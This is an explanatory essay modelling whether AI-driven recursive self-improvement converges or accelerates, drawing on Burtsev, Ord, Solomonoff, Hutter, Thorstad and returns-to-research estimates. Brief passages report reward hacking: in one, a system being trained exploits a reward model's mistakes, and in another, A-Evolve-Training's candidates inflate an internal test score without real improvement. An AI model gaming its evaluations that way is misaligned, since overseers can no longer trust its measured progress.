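The main difference from the simple research equation is that σ can change. A constant σ, like a constant β, never stops progress altogether. Burtsev instead considers a finite frontier, X, and in the main simulations sets f(x) = (1 − x/X)², which gives

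σ = 2 / (X − x).

Each time the remaining distance to X halves, σ doubles, so as long as χa stays bounded, the reproduction number must eventually fall below 1 and then towards zero. This is the finite-product argument expressed in logarithms. Since x is a logarithm, multiplying speedups means adding their logarithms, and a finite X means a finite total multiple. For example, a stack of five speedups of 1.2 times each has X = 5 × ln 1.2, or about 0.91.

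Burtsev simulates the model with several values of the feedback strength a. The simulations use a generation time of half a year and let χ rise from one half towards 1 as capability grows. Milestones at 50% and 80% of the way to X stand for artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. The peak reproduction numbers in the table follow from Burtsev's formula.

| Feedback strength, a | Peak reproduction number | Years to 50% | Years to 80% | Years between |
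|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21 | 74 | 53 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 13 | 25 | 12 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

The limit X is the same in every row, but Burtsev fixed it in advance, so the simulations are not evidence that real limits can't be moved. They show how much feedback can change the approach to a given limit. The strongest feedback cuts the time between the milestones from 72 years to less than six months. Even then, the reproduction number falls below 1 at about 87% of the way to X. With a = 0.5, the reproduction number stays far below 1, so feedback never amplifies itself, but the second milestone still arrives 22 years earlier.

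The dates are weak evidence of when the milestones will occur. Burtsev chose the baseline so that the first milestone would fall around 2050 without feedback, roughly in line with expert surveys, and chose the other values for illustration. No one has directly measured a, χ or σ for AI research.

Burtsev extends the model to several laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose two laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, and each also gains 0.5 from the other's improvements. Neither loop amplifies gains by itself, but the combined number is 1.2. Sharing research can therefore start a period of amplification, though the amplification still ends if all the laboratories face the same finite frontier.

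Burtsev regards X as the limit of one research paradigm rather than a final ceiling. A new architecture or training method could raise that limit and start another period of amplification.

### Gains on a bounded score

Diminishing returns also follow when a score has a maximum. Suppose a coding agent repeatedly revises its work, and its quality, scored from 0 to 1, never falls. If the first draft scores 0.6, later gains can total at most 0.4, so at most 40 revisions can each gain 0.01 or more. If the agent keeps improving forever, its gains must shrink towards zero.

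Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove this and check the algebra in Lean, a computer proof checker. Conversely, they prove that if every round gains at least some fixed amount, the score eventually passes any ceiling. Using several agents and keeping the best result in each round uses up the remaining room for improvement faster without adding to the total, much as feedback does with a finite stack of speedups.

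They also measured the gains of real coding agents. An agent had four rounds to fix each of 55 reported problems in open-source software, with five runs per problem in each test condition. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model, the best score so far rose by an average of 0.156 in the first round after the initial attempt, then by 0.068 and 0.029. With the weaker Claude Haiku, the gains were 0.097, 0.036 and 0.033.

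This pattern fits the theorem but does not show why the gains shrink. The agent stopped working on a problem once it passed the tests, so later averages included zeros for solved problems, and the problems that remained were harder. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also compared 401 AI-assisted programming sessions at a company with 9,395 sessions from before AI tools. In both groups, the amount of code that programmers changed fell in a similar way over a session. People tend to make large changes first and polish later, so the pattern could arise without a limit specific to AI.

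*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the share of tasks that successively larger models can solve. If each model can solve every task its predecessor could, this share never falls, and it cannot exceed 1, so the share of newly solvable tasks must shrink towards zero.

Results of this kind apply to the score, which may level off while the underlying ability keeps growing. If a program takes 10 seconds to run and doubles in speed with every revision, the revisions save 5 seconds, then 2.5, then 1.25. The total time saved cannot exceed 10 seconds, so the savings from each revision shrink towards zero even though the speed grows without limit. Likewise, a model that halves its error rate with each generation gains less and less on a test, while the average number of questions between errors keeps doubling.

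Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails for unbounded measures such as transactions per second. They still expect progress on such measures to level off, partly because useful changes become harder to find, but they argue for this rather than prove it. Research speed is also unbounded, so their result for bounded scores cannot replace the premises about the list of speedups.

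### How high the limit could be

A finite limit can be very high. If the list in the earlier example held fifty speedups of 1.2 times instead of five, the limit would be about 9,100 instead of 2.49. If each speedup still took 10 weeks of work at the original speed, all fifty would arrive within 60 weeks with feedback. If each speedup instead took 1.2 times as much work as the one before, the growing difficulty would exactly cancel the feedback, and the fifty speedups would take 500 weeks to reach the same limit.

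Whether a list of speedups converges also has little to do with how large the total speedup is in practice. A list of 100 doublings converges, to a factor of about 10^30. An endless list with a_k = 0.01/k does not converge, but it takes nearly 10^30 speedups to double the original speed. The converging list could therefore matter far more over any period that people care about.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) examines how much progress would occur before a software intelligence explosion "fizzles out". It estimates about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These estimates are judgements based on a model with uncertain inputs, but they show that someone can accept the convergence argument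 and still expect very rapid change.

The proof also assumes that the list is finite, and how well this assumption holds depends on what researchers are speeding up. If they only improve the code that runs one learning method on a fixed set of chips, the total speedup should have a limit however many improvements they find, because the computation needs some minimum number of operations and the chips have a peak rate. A new learning method can require different operations, so the old limit need not apply to it.

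## Why a stream of new learning methods need not converge

A spam filter that only counts words cannot distinguish "the bank owes the customer" from "the customer owes the bank", because both contain the same words. Making the counting a thousand times as fast would not change this. A filter that also learns from word order can distinguish them, and it can be improved in ways that a word counter cannot, such as by changing how much of a message it considers at once.

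The convergence argument assumes a fixed list of speedups, but new learning methods can add to the list. Suppose each method allows only five speedups of 1.2 times each, which together make research at most 2.49 times as fast. If the gains carry over and the next method allows five more, the limit rises to 6.2. A third method raises it to 15.4, and ten methods raise it to about 9,100. The total speedup can grow without limit, even though each method's contribution is bounded, as long as new methods keep coming and their gains do not shrink too quickly.

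The argument requires only that the best version of each method beat the best version of the previous one by a large enough margin. Gains from one method need not carry over to the next, and they do not always do so.

### Chalmers on extendible methods

Chalmers (2010) discusses a similar idea in *The Singularity*. He calls a method of creating intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it and get more intelligent systems as a result. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible, because parents who got better at reproducing would not have cleverer children as a result. In a 2009 talk that The New Atlantis covered, Chalmers said that brain emulation, which copies a brain into software, is not extendible either. A more faithful copy is at best as clever as the original. Machine learning looks extendible, because researchers can improve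 the learning algorithm or train for longer.

The argument about learning methods requires more than extendibility. A method that allowed only five improvements would still be extendible. For progress to continue without limit, either researchers must be able to extend one method forever, or the systems that each method produces must help find the next one.

Chalmers also lists obstacles to an intelligence explosion, including diminishing returns, limits to intelligence itself and local maxima. At a local maximum, every small change makes a system worse, although a very different system would be better. New learning methods offer a way out of local maxima, but they would not remove a limit on intelligence itself.

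### Hutter on speed and intelligence

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguishes a speed explosion, in which computing resources grow rapidly, from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rapidly rises far beyond the human level. If a computer running a society of simulated people doubles in speed, the people and their surroundings speed up together. They make the same decisions as before and notice nothing, unless they can see the outside world, which now seems to move at half speed.

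Hutter raises the same issue for software. If two programs give the same output for every input, it is not clear that the faster one is more intelligent. A program that already plays tic-tac-toe perfectly cannot play better by running faster.

Hutter acknowledges that the line between speed and intelligence is not sharp. A thinker that speeds up while its surroundings do not has more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions. Many algorithms give better answers when they run for longer, though on realistic learning problems they tend to level off short of the best answer. Speed can therefore increase intelligence somewhat, but how much depends on the algorithm, which a new learning method changes.

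Hutter considers an intelligence explosion implausible in a simulated society with fixed computing resources, "even with algorithmic improvements". He gives little argument for this judgement, but it directly opposes the case for an unending stream of methods.

Hutter's formal measure of intelligence also has a maximum. It scores an agent from 0 to 1 by its average performance over all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. The ideal agent AIXI, which no real computer can run, gets the highest possible score. All progress on this scale converges, but Hutter shows that rescaling the score can hide this. If a chess program's score I rises steadily towards 1, then 1/(1−I) goes to infinity, although the program is only getting slightly closer to perfect play.

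### Ord's theorem

If gains never run out, the next issue is how quickly they can accumulate. The philosopher Toby Ord works this out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by Forethought. Ord treats the feedback loop as a series of separate cycles:

- A_n is capability after n cycles.
- ΔA_n is the gain from one cycle, A_(n+1) − A_n.
- T_n is the generation time of the nth cycle.

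Capability goes to infinity in finite time if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times have a finite sum. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzle about completing infinitely many steps.
2. The gains have an infinite sum. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many cycles can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is finite on every date. If the gains have a finite sum, capability never passes a fixed level, however many cycles finish. If the generation times have a finite sum but the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many cycles finish within a finite time, and capability passes every level before that time is up.

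Doing very well on one condition cannot make up for failing the other. Suppose the nth cycle takes 1/n weeks and multiplies capability A by 2^A. Capability grows extremely fast, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so capability remains finite after any number of weeks. Now suppose the nth cycle takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 weeks, and adds only 1/n to capability. The times add up to about 100.6 weeks, while the gains have an infinite sum, so capability passes every finite level before week 101.

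The earlier example of speedups of 1.2 times, each needing 10 weeks of work at the original speed, satisfies both conditions if the supply never ends. The waits are 10 weeks, 8.3 weeks, 6.9 weeks and so on, each 1.2 times shorter than the last. Their sum is

10 / (1 − 1/1.2) = 60 weeks.

The speed of research therefore exceeds any finite level before week 60. The last column of the table shows what happens if every cycle takes at least one week, for instance because someone has to test each change.

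| Speedups found | Speed | Week, with no minimum | Week, with a one-week minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 35.9 | 35.9 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 50.3 | 50.3 |
| 13 | 10.7 | 54.4 | 54.4 |
| 20 | 38 | 58.4 | 61.4 |
| 50 | 9,100 | 59.99 | 91.4 |
| 100 | 83 million | just under 60 | 141.4 |

The minimum makes no difference for the first 13 speedups. After that, the speed grows by a factor of 1.2 every week, doubling about every 3.8 weeks. It still grows without bound, but only exponentially, so it is finite on every date.

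Models built on differential equations miss this effect because they let improvements compound at every instant. Anbar Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, prove that if capability I always grows at a rate of at least a·I^p, with p above 1, it reaches infinity no later than time

I(0)^(1−p) / (a(p−1)).

For example, if capability I starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate of I² per week, it reaches infinity after one week. If the gain of I² instead arrives once a week, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after five weeks, but it is finite on every date. The research equation likewise predicts infinite capability in finite time when returns to research are above 1, but only because it leaves out generation time.

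Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a new way to print chips takes decades and improving the initial training of a model takes months, while an agent can rewrite the code around its own model in seconds. But the fastest loops cover only a small part of AI research, and their gains would probably run out if the other parts made no progress. New learning methods are likely to have fairly long generation times, because researchers have to train models to test them.

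Ord therefore expects the growth rate to rise while AI takes over research and shortens each cycle. Growth would then settle into a faster exponential and eventually level off at some limit. Even if methods had no limit, acceleration would sustain itself only if cycles kept getting shorter or the percentage gain per cycle kept rising.

Both conditions in the theorem concern the whole infinite series of cycles, so no finite record can show whether they hold. A rising growth rate, for example, does not imply that a measure of AI capability will become infinite by some date. If the measure grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than exponential but still finite on every date.

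### Solomonoff's faster computers

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) gave an early model in which generation times shrink to zero. Human researchers were doubling computer speed about every two years. Suppose AI systems take over that research and run on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years. The AI systems then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, by which point the speed has passed every finite level.

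According to Ord, the roboticist Hans Moravec later found that speeds need not double each time for the total wait to be finite. If the nth generation of computers is n² times as fast as the first, the waits are 2 years, 6 months, about 12 weeks and so on, which add up to 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the waits are 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. Their sum is infinite, so the speed grows without limit but never reaches infinity.

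Solomonoff's loop is a useful comparison, although it improves hardware and so would not count as a software intelligence explosion. Every gain in it is a pure speedup, so the AI researchers get faster but never have to get better at research. An endless stream of speedups would therefore diverge just as an endless stream of learning methods would.

### Whether methods run out

Ord's theorem treats all gains alike. It shows that divergence is possible but gives no reason to think it likely. The contrast between speedups and learning methods depends on the factual claim that speedups run out and methods do not.

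The claim about speedups is well supported as long as the learning method and the chips stay the same, but the claim about methods has much less support. Researchers have kept finding new methods for about seventy years, and nobody knows of a limit on methods as definite as a chip's peak rate. Still, that record is weak evidence that the discoveries will never end.

On fixed hardware, the supply of methods must be finite. A memory of M bits can hold at most 2^M programs, and one of these must be the best by any given measure. This limit has little practical importance, since even for one gigabyte the number of possible programs has about 2.4 billion digits. But it does mean that learning methods can avoid a ceiling only in the sense that they keep raising it for as long as matters in practice, rather than forever.

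### Ideas get harder to find

Even if useful methods never run out, each may take more work to find than the last. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured how much research different fields needed to keep growing. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Research productivity showed a similar decline in nearly every area studied, including farming and medicine.

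Whether this would stop a feedback loop depends on how fast the difficulty rises. Chips went through roughly 21 doublings in that period, so an 18-fold increase means that each doubling took about 15% more research than the one before. Adding this to Solomonoff's model makes little difference, because the researchers become twice as fast with each doubling while the research gets only 15% harder. The doublings take 2 years, 1.15 years, 0.66 years and so on, and the total rises from 4 years to about 4.7.

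By contrast, the same study's estimate for the US economy as a whole implies that each doubling of productivity needs about 8.6 times as much research as the one before. Even if researchers worked twice as fast after each doubling, the next would still take about 4.3 times as long. If the first doubling took 2 years, the next three would take about 9, 37 and 159 years. Productivity would have no upper limit, but its growth would soon be too slow to matter.

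Both calculations assume that a researcher who thinks twice as fast makes progress twice as fast. This is generous for chips, since new factories take years to build and cost more with each generation. Still, the comparison shows that ideas can get harder to find both in a loop that speeds up and in one that nearly stalls. Nobody can tell from chips or the wider economy which kind of loop the search for learning methods resembles.

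The philosopher David Thorstad uses this evidence in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). The hypothesis is that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, which its defenders, including Chalmers, have not provided. Besides the rising difficulty of research, the paper cites bottlenecks, physical limits and limited resources. It also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance on tasks such as chess and Go.

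Ord explains that Elo ratings, the usual measure of strength in chess and Go, are logarithms of a more basic measure based on the odds of winning. A steady rise in Elo therefore means exponential growth in those odds. The data show no sign of a ceiling on either scale, because a rating that rises linearly can keep rising forever.

Thorstad's case is strongest against self-sustaining acceleration, which requires improvements to outpace rising difficulty for a long time. It is weaker against the claim that progress continues without limit, because rising difficulty alone would not rule that out, though physical limits would.

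### Self-revision without outside information

Another reply is that a system cannot keep improving if it only works on itself. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* collects the formal results behind this view, which depend heavily on their assumptions.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) considers an agent that can rewrite every part of itself, including the procedure it uses to improve itself. Let A stand for everything the agent can consult, such as databases and tools. A yes-or-no problem is solvable with A if some program with access to A answers every instance correctly. Lu proves that the agent can never solve any other yes-or-no problems, however often it rewrites itself, because one ordinary program with access to A could simulate the agent step by step, including all its rewriting.

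The theorem assumes that the agent is deterministic, that it answers every instance exactly and that each rewrite is computable from A. It sets no limit on time or memory. The class of solvable problems therefore already includes everything any program could do with the same resources, even if it took a billion years. An AI system could go from playing tic-tac-toe to designing medicines without leaving the class.

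Lu states that the theorem puts no ceiling on practical improvement, and gives the example of an agent that has a slow program for some problem and stores each answer it works out. The range of questions it can answer quickly keeps growing for as long as it has room for them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* cites an earlier version of Lu's work as ruling out the "qualitative capability jump" that people expect from self-improvement. That reads too much into the theorem, because a jump can be enormous in practice and still stay within the class.

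Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, examine a case closer to AI practice, in which a model learns from its predecessor's output. Let Q be the probabilities that the old model gives to different texts, and R those of the new one. If the new model trains only to predict the old model's output, its average loss is

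H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

H(Q), the entropy of Q, does not depend on the new model. D(Q‖R) measures how far R is from Q, and it is zero only when they are identical. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy, so this kind of training does not tend to produce improvement.

Copies made from a limited number of samples get worse. Suppose each new model reproduces the frequencies in N samples from the previous model, and measure diversity by the chance that two random outputs differ. On average, each generation loses a fraction 1/N of its diversity. With 100 samples per generation, half the diversity is gone after about 69 generations.

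These results assume that the new model is trained only to match the old one and that nothing selects the better outputs. Zenil and colleagues accept that a proof checker, the rules of a game or a program's measured running time can provide that selection, even if the model generates all its own training data. By this standard AlphaEvolve is not a closed system, because it times its candidate programs on real chips.

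A model may also need less outside information than it seems. Suppose each generation learns partly from a fixed outside source and partly from its predecessor. If the outside share is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the gap between the model and the source shrinks to zero, even though the share does too. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the gap never falls below half its original size. The same infinite-product test applies here, to the fraction of the gap that remains after each generation. Zenil and colleagues use it to correct the claim that the outside share must stay above some fixed level, a claim the survey still attributes to Zenil's work. Even when the gap shrinks to zero, the model only comes to match the source, and going beyond it requires some way to tell which outputs are better.

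Information theory sets a further limit, because processing data cannot add information about the world that the data did not contain. However, a system may be far from using all the information it has. Zenil and colleagues give the example of a list of 1,024 places with a single mark at an unknown position. The list holds 10 bits of information about where the mark is, but someone who has checked half the places has learned only 5.5 bits on average. Faster or better search gets more out of the same data. Improvement on fixed data therefore has a limit, but that limit may be far above what current methods reach.

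In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) argues that even a closed system can improve far beyond its initial data, but it needs feedback that reflects the real goal, a broad enough range of experience, and enough computing capacity. Schaul imagines an agent that writes mathematical proofs, has a proof checker test them, and keeps the proved results for later use. Its collection of results grows until it includes the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproven when the paper was written.

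Schaul's conclusion is compatible with that of Zenil and colleagues, because both require a reliable standard that the model cannot change. Schaul places the proof checker inside the closed system, while Zenil and colleagues count it as outside correction because the model's beliefs do not affect whether a proof passes. Schaul concedes that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty and that no training method in 2024 gave good enough feedback for language in general. For example, a reward model trained on human preferences can run without people, but the system being trained may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

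Experiments supply such a standard in the search for new learning methods, but it can fail if the tests are poor. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes A-Evolve-Training, an AI system that ran four rounds of further training on an existing language model over several weeks, with no human in the loop. Partway through, its candidates were setting records on its internal test without improving on an external measure. The system detected the mismatch and began to treat suspiciously high internal scores as a reason to reject a candidate. It could do this only because it had the external results for comparison.

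## The objection that efficiency speeds up the search for better methods

Much of the search for new learning methods runs on chips. Researchers train small models to test ideas, discard most of the ideas, and try the rest on larger models. A faster kernel lets a laboratory test more ideas each month, though it does not supply the ideas. If speedups bring new methods sooner, and new methods allow further speedups, the limit on any one set of speedups may matter little.

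### How cheaper computation helps the search

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue for this view in detail in a 2025 Forethought report. They ask what more efficient software would provide if AI systems could do every task in software research.

Greater efficiency would provide more AI researchers. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a developer that finishes training can run many copies on the same chips. Eth and Davidson estimated that the number of copies was probably in the hundreds of thousands in 2025, and expected it to reach many millions within a few years. Each copy might do much less than a human researcher, though. If the first AI systems to match experts needed thousands of seconds of thought to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would equal only a few thousand experts. Efficiency gains would then raise the equivalent number of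 experts, much as population growth adds to a human workforce. Tadepalli also makes this comparison.

Experiments would need less compute too. If better algorithms let a laptop train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. Plentiful AI labour could also get more out of each experiment by finding bugs before a run starts and stopping the run once the result is clear.

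Training runs could also get shorter. If training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could use a factor of 10 to train a larger model and the remaining factor of 3 to cut a two-month run to 20 days. The next model would be more capable and arrive sooner.

Suppose each new learning method allows five speedups of 1.2 times, which together make research 2.49 times as fast. Suppose also that the first method takes 100 weeks to find, each later method takes twice as much work as the one before, and finding the speedups takes no time. Without the speedups, the first three methods would take 100, 200 and 400 weeks. With the speedups, they would take 100, 80 and 65 weeks, so the search would accelerate, but only because each new method brings a fresh set of bounded speedups. If each method took three times as much work as the last, the times would be 100, 121 and 145 weeks, and the search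 would slow down even with the speedups.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Whether the search accelerates therefore depends on how fast its difficulty rises. The returns to research, r, measure this. Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort in periods when people did the research. For computer vision, they use an Epoch AI analysis that measures effort by the number of researchers in the field. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every nine months from 2012 to 2022, and the central estimate of r was 1.4. At that value, each halving takes about 1.64 times as much research as the one before. Each halving would also double an automated workforce, so the next one would come sooner.

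| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Solvers for logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is a 28% yearly improvement in the median class of algorithm divided by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson warn against relying on it. They consider computer vision more relevant to leading AI systems than chess, logic problems or linear programming.

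Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates. Fine-tuning, better tools around a model and faster inference multiply the gains from better training, which could raise r by up to a factor of 2. New capabilities could plausibly raise it by another factor of 2. This gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. However, hardware grew rapidly during the years that supplied the data, and each increase let researchers try algorithms at a scale where easy improvements remained. Fixed hardware would end that supply of easy improvements, so they lower their guess to about 0.5 to 2. These adjustments are judgements, and each is large enough to move most of the table's values across 1.

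Progress can be fast for a while even if r is below 1. Suppose software quality doubles in the first month after full automation and r is 0.7. Each doubling then takes about 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about 30-fold in under a year. With r at 3, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

Ho and Whitfill (2025) made new estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central values for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The value for language models is the highest, with a 90% interval of about 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields include values below 1.

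Measuring research effort by OpenAI's inputs gives a lower estimate of r. From late 2022, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models grew about threefold. If compute accounts for two thirds of research input, r is about 0.96. But this measure omits university research, which also benefits OpenAI and probably grew more slowly than OpenAI did, so including it would raise r. Counting papers has a similar problem, because ideas cross between fields. For example, the transformer uses residual connections, which owe much to work on computer vision.

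Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate. They average the estimates for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last, and progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 is high. It means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers never duplicated one another's work and became more productive in larger groups. When growth in the data is steady, we can estimate the ratio λ/β but not λ itself. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months.

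Errors in the data could make estimates of r too high or too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that some earlier analyses used estimates of software progress that were too low, and correcting them makes an explosion seem more likely. But the same analyses ignored scale-dependent innovations, whose benefits depend on growing compute. Chan and colleagues add that the estimates of r for AI measure how efficiently models are trained, whereas the number of AI researchers depends more directly on how efficiently they run. Nobody knows whether research yields similar returns for training and running models.

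### What a one-off speedup changes

Suppose that researchers find a stack of constant-factor speedups that doubles the research each chip can do, and then find no more. In the research equation, this is equivalent to doubling the stock of compute, C, once. The growth rate of software quality is

growth rate = δ C^λ A^(λ−β).

Take λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, so that r = 0.75. The doubling immediately multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.6, or 1.52. But software then improves faster and uses up the easy improvements sooner. Solving the equation gives

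A^(β−λ) = A_0^(β−λ) + (β−λ) δ C^λ t,

where A_0 is software quality at the start and t is time. After a long time the starting term hardly matters, and A is proportional to C^(λ/(β−λ)), which here is C³. The doubling therefore eventually makes software 8 times as good as it would otherwise have been on the same date. The growth rate, however, approaches 1/((β−λ)t), or 5/t, whatever the value of C.

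The table assumes that the growth rate would have started at 100% a year, compounding continuously.

| Years | Growth rate without the doubling | Growth rate with it | Software quality relative to no doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 152% | 1 |
| 1 | 83% | 116% | 1.5 times |
| 10 | 33% | 38% | 4.4 times |
| 100 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 7.4 times |

With a thousandfold speedup, the growth rate would start 63 times as high and software would eventually be a billion times better than without it, but progress would still slow down.

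Now take λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, so that r = 1.33. The growth rate rises as software improves, and A passes every finite level at time

1 / ((λ−β) × initial growth rate).

Doubling compute multiplies the initial growth rate by 2^0.8, or 1.74, and divides the time to blow-up by the same factor. If growth would otherwise have started at 100% a year, the blow-up comes after 2.9 years instead of 5. In reality, generation times would prevent a literal blow-up, but the acceleration would still come much sooner.

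The objection is therefore right that a speedup can greatly affect dates and levels. In these examples, though, r determines whether progress accelerates, and the speedup does not change r.

The effect also depends on the size of the speedup. If AlphaEvolve's 1% saving had applied to all of a laboratory's compute, then with r at 1.33, a blow-up five years away would come about two weeks sooner. A 6% speedup, roughly the ceiling for the Gemini kernel, would bring it forward by 12 weeks. With r at 0.75, the same two speedups would eventually make software about 3% and 19% better, respectively.

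### When a speedup could change the regime

The calculations hold λ, β and the structure of the loop fixed. A speedup that changed any of these could turn a slowing loop into an accelerating one.

A speedup might, for instance, make a decisive experiment feasible. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as the performance target got harder, so a laboratory that could run only small experiments might have seen little benefit and dropped the idea. For a speedup to change the regime in this way, the experiment would have to need too much compute now but become feasible once the stack of speedups reached its ceiling, and no smaller experiment could be enough to settle the question. The discovery would also have to raise r or open up a continuing supply of new methods, since one extra method with a bounded gain would be another one-off improvement.

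On fixed chips, an experiment that needs twice as much compute usually takes twice as long. A laboratory that can get a result in three months with a twofold speedup could therefore usually get it in six months without one. The speedup determines whether the laboratory gets the result at all only if something rules out the longer run, such as a model that does not fit in memory or a limit on how long anyone will fund the work.

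Automating a blocked step could have a larger effect. Suppose people must review every experimental result and the number of reviewers is fixed. Useful research effort then cannot exceed what the reviewers can handle, however many AI researchers there are. At that limit, the growth rate is proportional to A^(−β), so it falls as software improves. If AI takes over the review, research effort can grow with A again, and the exponent becomes λ−β. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, the exponent rises from −0.6 to 0.2, so progress accelerates instead of slowing down.

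A constant-factor speedup could cause this switch if AI already reviews results well enough but uses too much compute to be worthwhile. If compute use must fall by a third, for example, a stack of speedups with a ceiling of 2.49 is enough, but one with a ceiling of 1.2 is not. If AI cannot do the review however long it runs, making it faster will not help, and the loop needs a capability gain.

Burtsev's model allows for partial versions of this change, because extra compute can increase the share of potential gains that survives testing and reaches the next system. In the earlier example, half the potential gain survived and the reproduction number was 0.75. If cheaper testing let 80% survive, the reproduction number would be 1.2, and the effect would grow instead of dying away.

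Shortening the cycle is less likely to change whether a gain grows or dies away. In Burtsev's model, the reproduction number does not depend on the generation time. If the number is 1.5, cutting the generation time from six months to three raises the maximum growth of a small gain from 1.5-fold to 2.25-fold every six months. If the number is below 1, a shorter cycle makes the gain die away sooner.

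The cycle could instead keep getting shorter. Eth and Davidson suggest that training runs could eventually approach zero duration if each is somewhat shorter than the last. But runs of 60 days, 45 days, 37.5 days and so on, with each reduction half the previous one, never fall below 30 days. Runs that do approach zero must also meet Ord's Zeno condition, that their total duration is finite. They meet it if each run takes a third as long as the last, since runs of 60, 20, 6.7 days and so on approach a total of 90 days.

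Each repeat of that threefold reduction requires a new efficiency gain. Speedups whose combined effect is bounded cannot supply these gains forever, so further gains would eventually have to come from new learning methods. Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, expects some minimum generation time to remain regardless. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, and that nobody has direct evidence of how much such delays would slow progress. Eth and Davidson think developers could avoid some of the delay by improving existing models through fine-tuning, prompting and better tools, which take less time than training a new model.

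### How much the freed compute buys

Research needs both researchers and compute for experiments, and extra AI researchers may not be able to make up for a shortage of experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a fixed amount of the other, but if it is below 1, the fixed input eventually limits total output.

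*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay by Davidson, gives an example in which the elasticity is about 0.83 and an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. The exact limit in the formula is 2^5, or 32, if researchers and compute start with equal weight. With an elasticity of one half, the limit is 2, the same as Amdahl's ceiling when half of a job cannot speed up. A limit of 30 would still allow ten years of progress in four months, so the value of the elasticity matters as much as whether it is below 1.

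In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily compute can replace labour, using the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If the companies responded by greatly increasing compute per employee, that would suggest compute can replace labour. Whitfill and Wu fitted two models to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

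One model measures research compute directly and gives an elasticity of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so researchers and compute can readily replace each other. The other measures how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest AI models. Although compute got cheaper, those AI models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive. The elasticity is then −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers would contribute nothing without extra experiments.

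Whitfill and Wu work out what the elasticity implies once AI can replace human researchers. Let γ be the weight of compute in research when the elasticity is exactly 1. In the notation of the research equation, their conditions for explosive growth are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β, or r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | (1−γ)λ > β |
| Below 1 | β < 0 |

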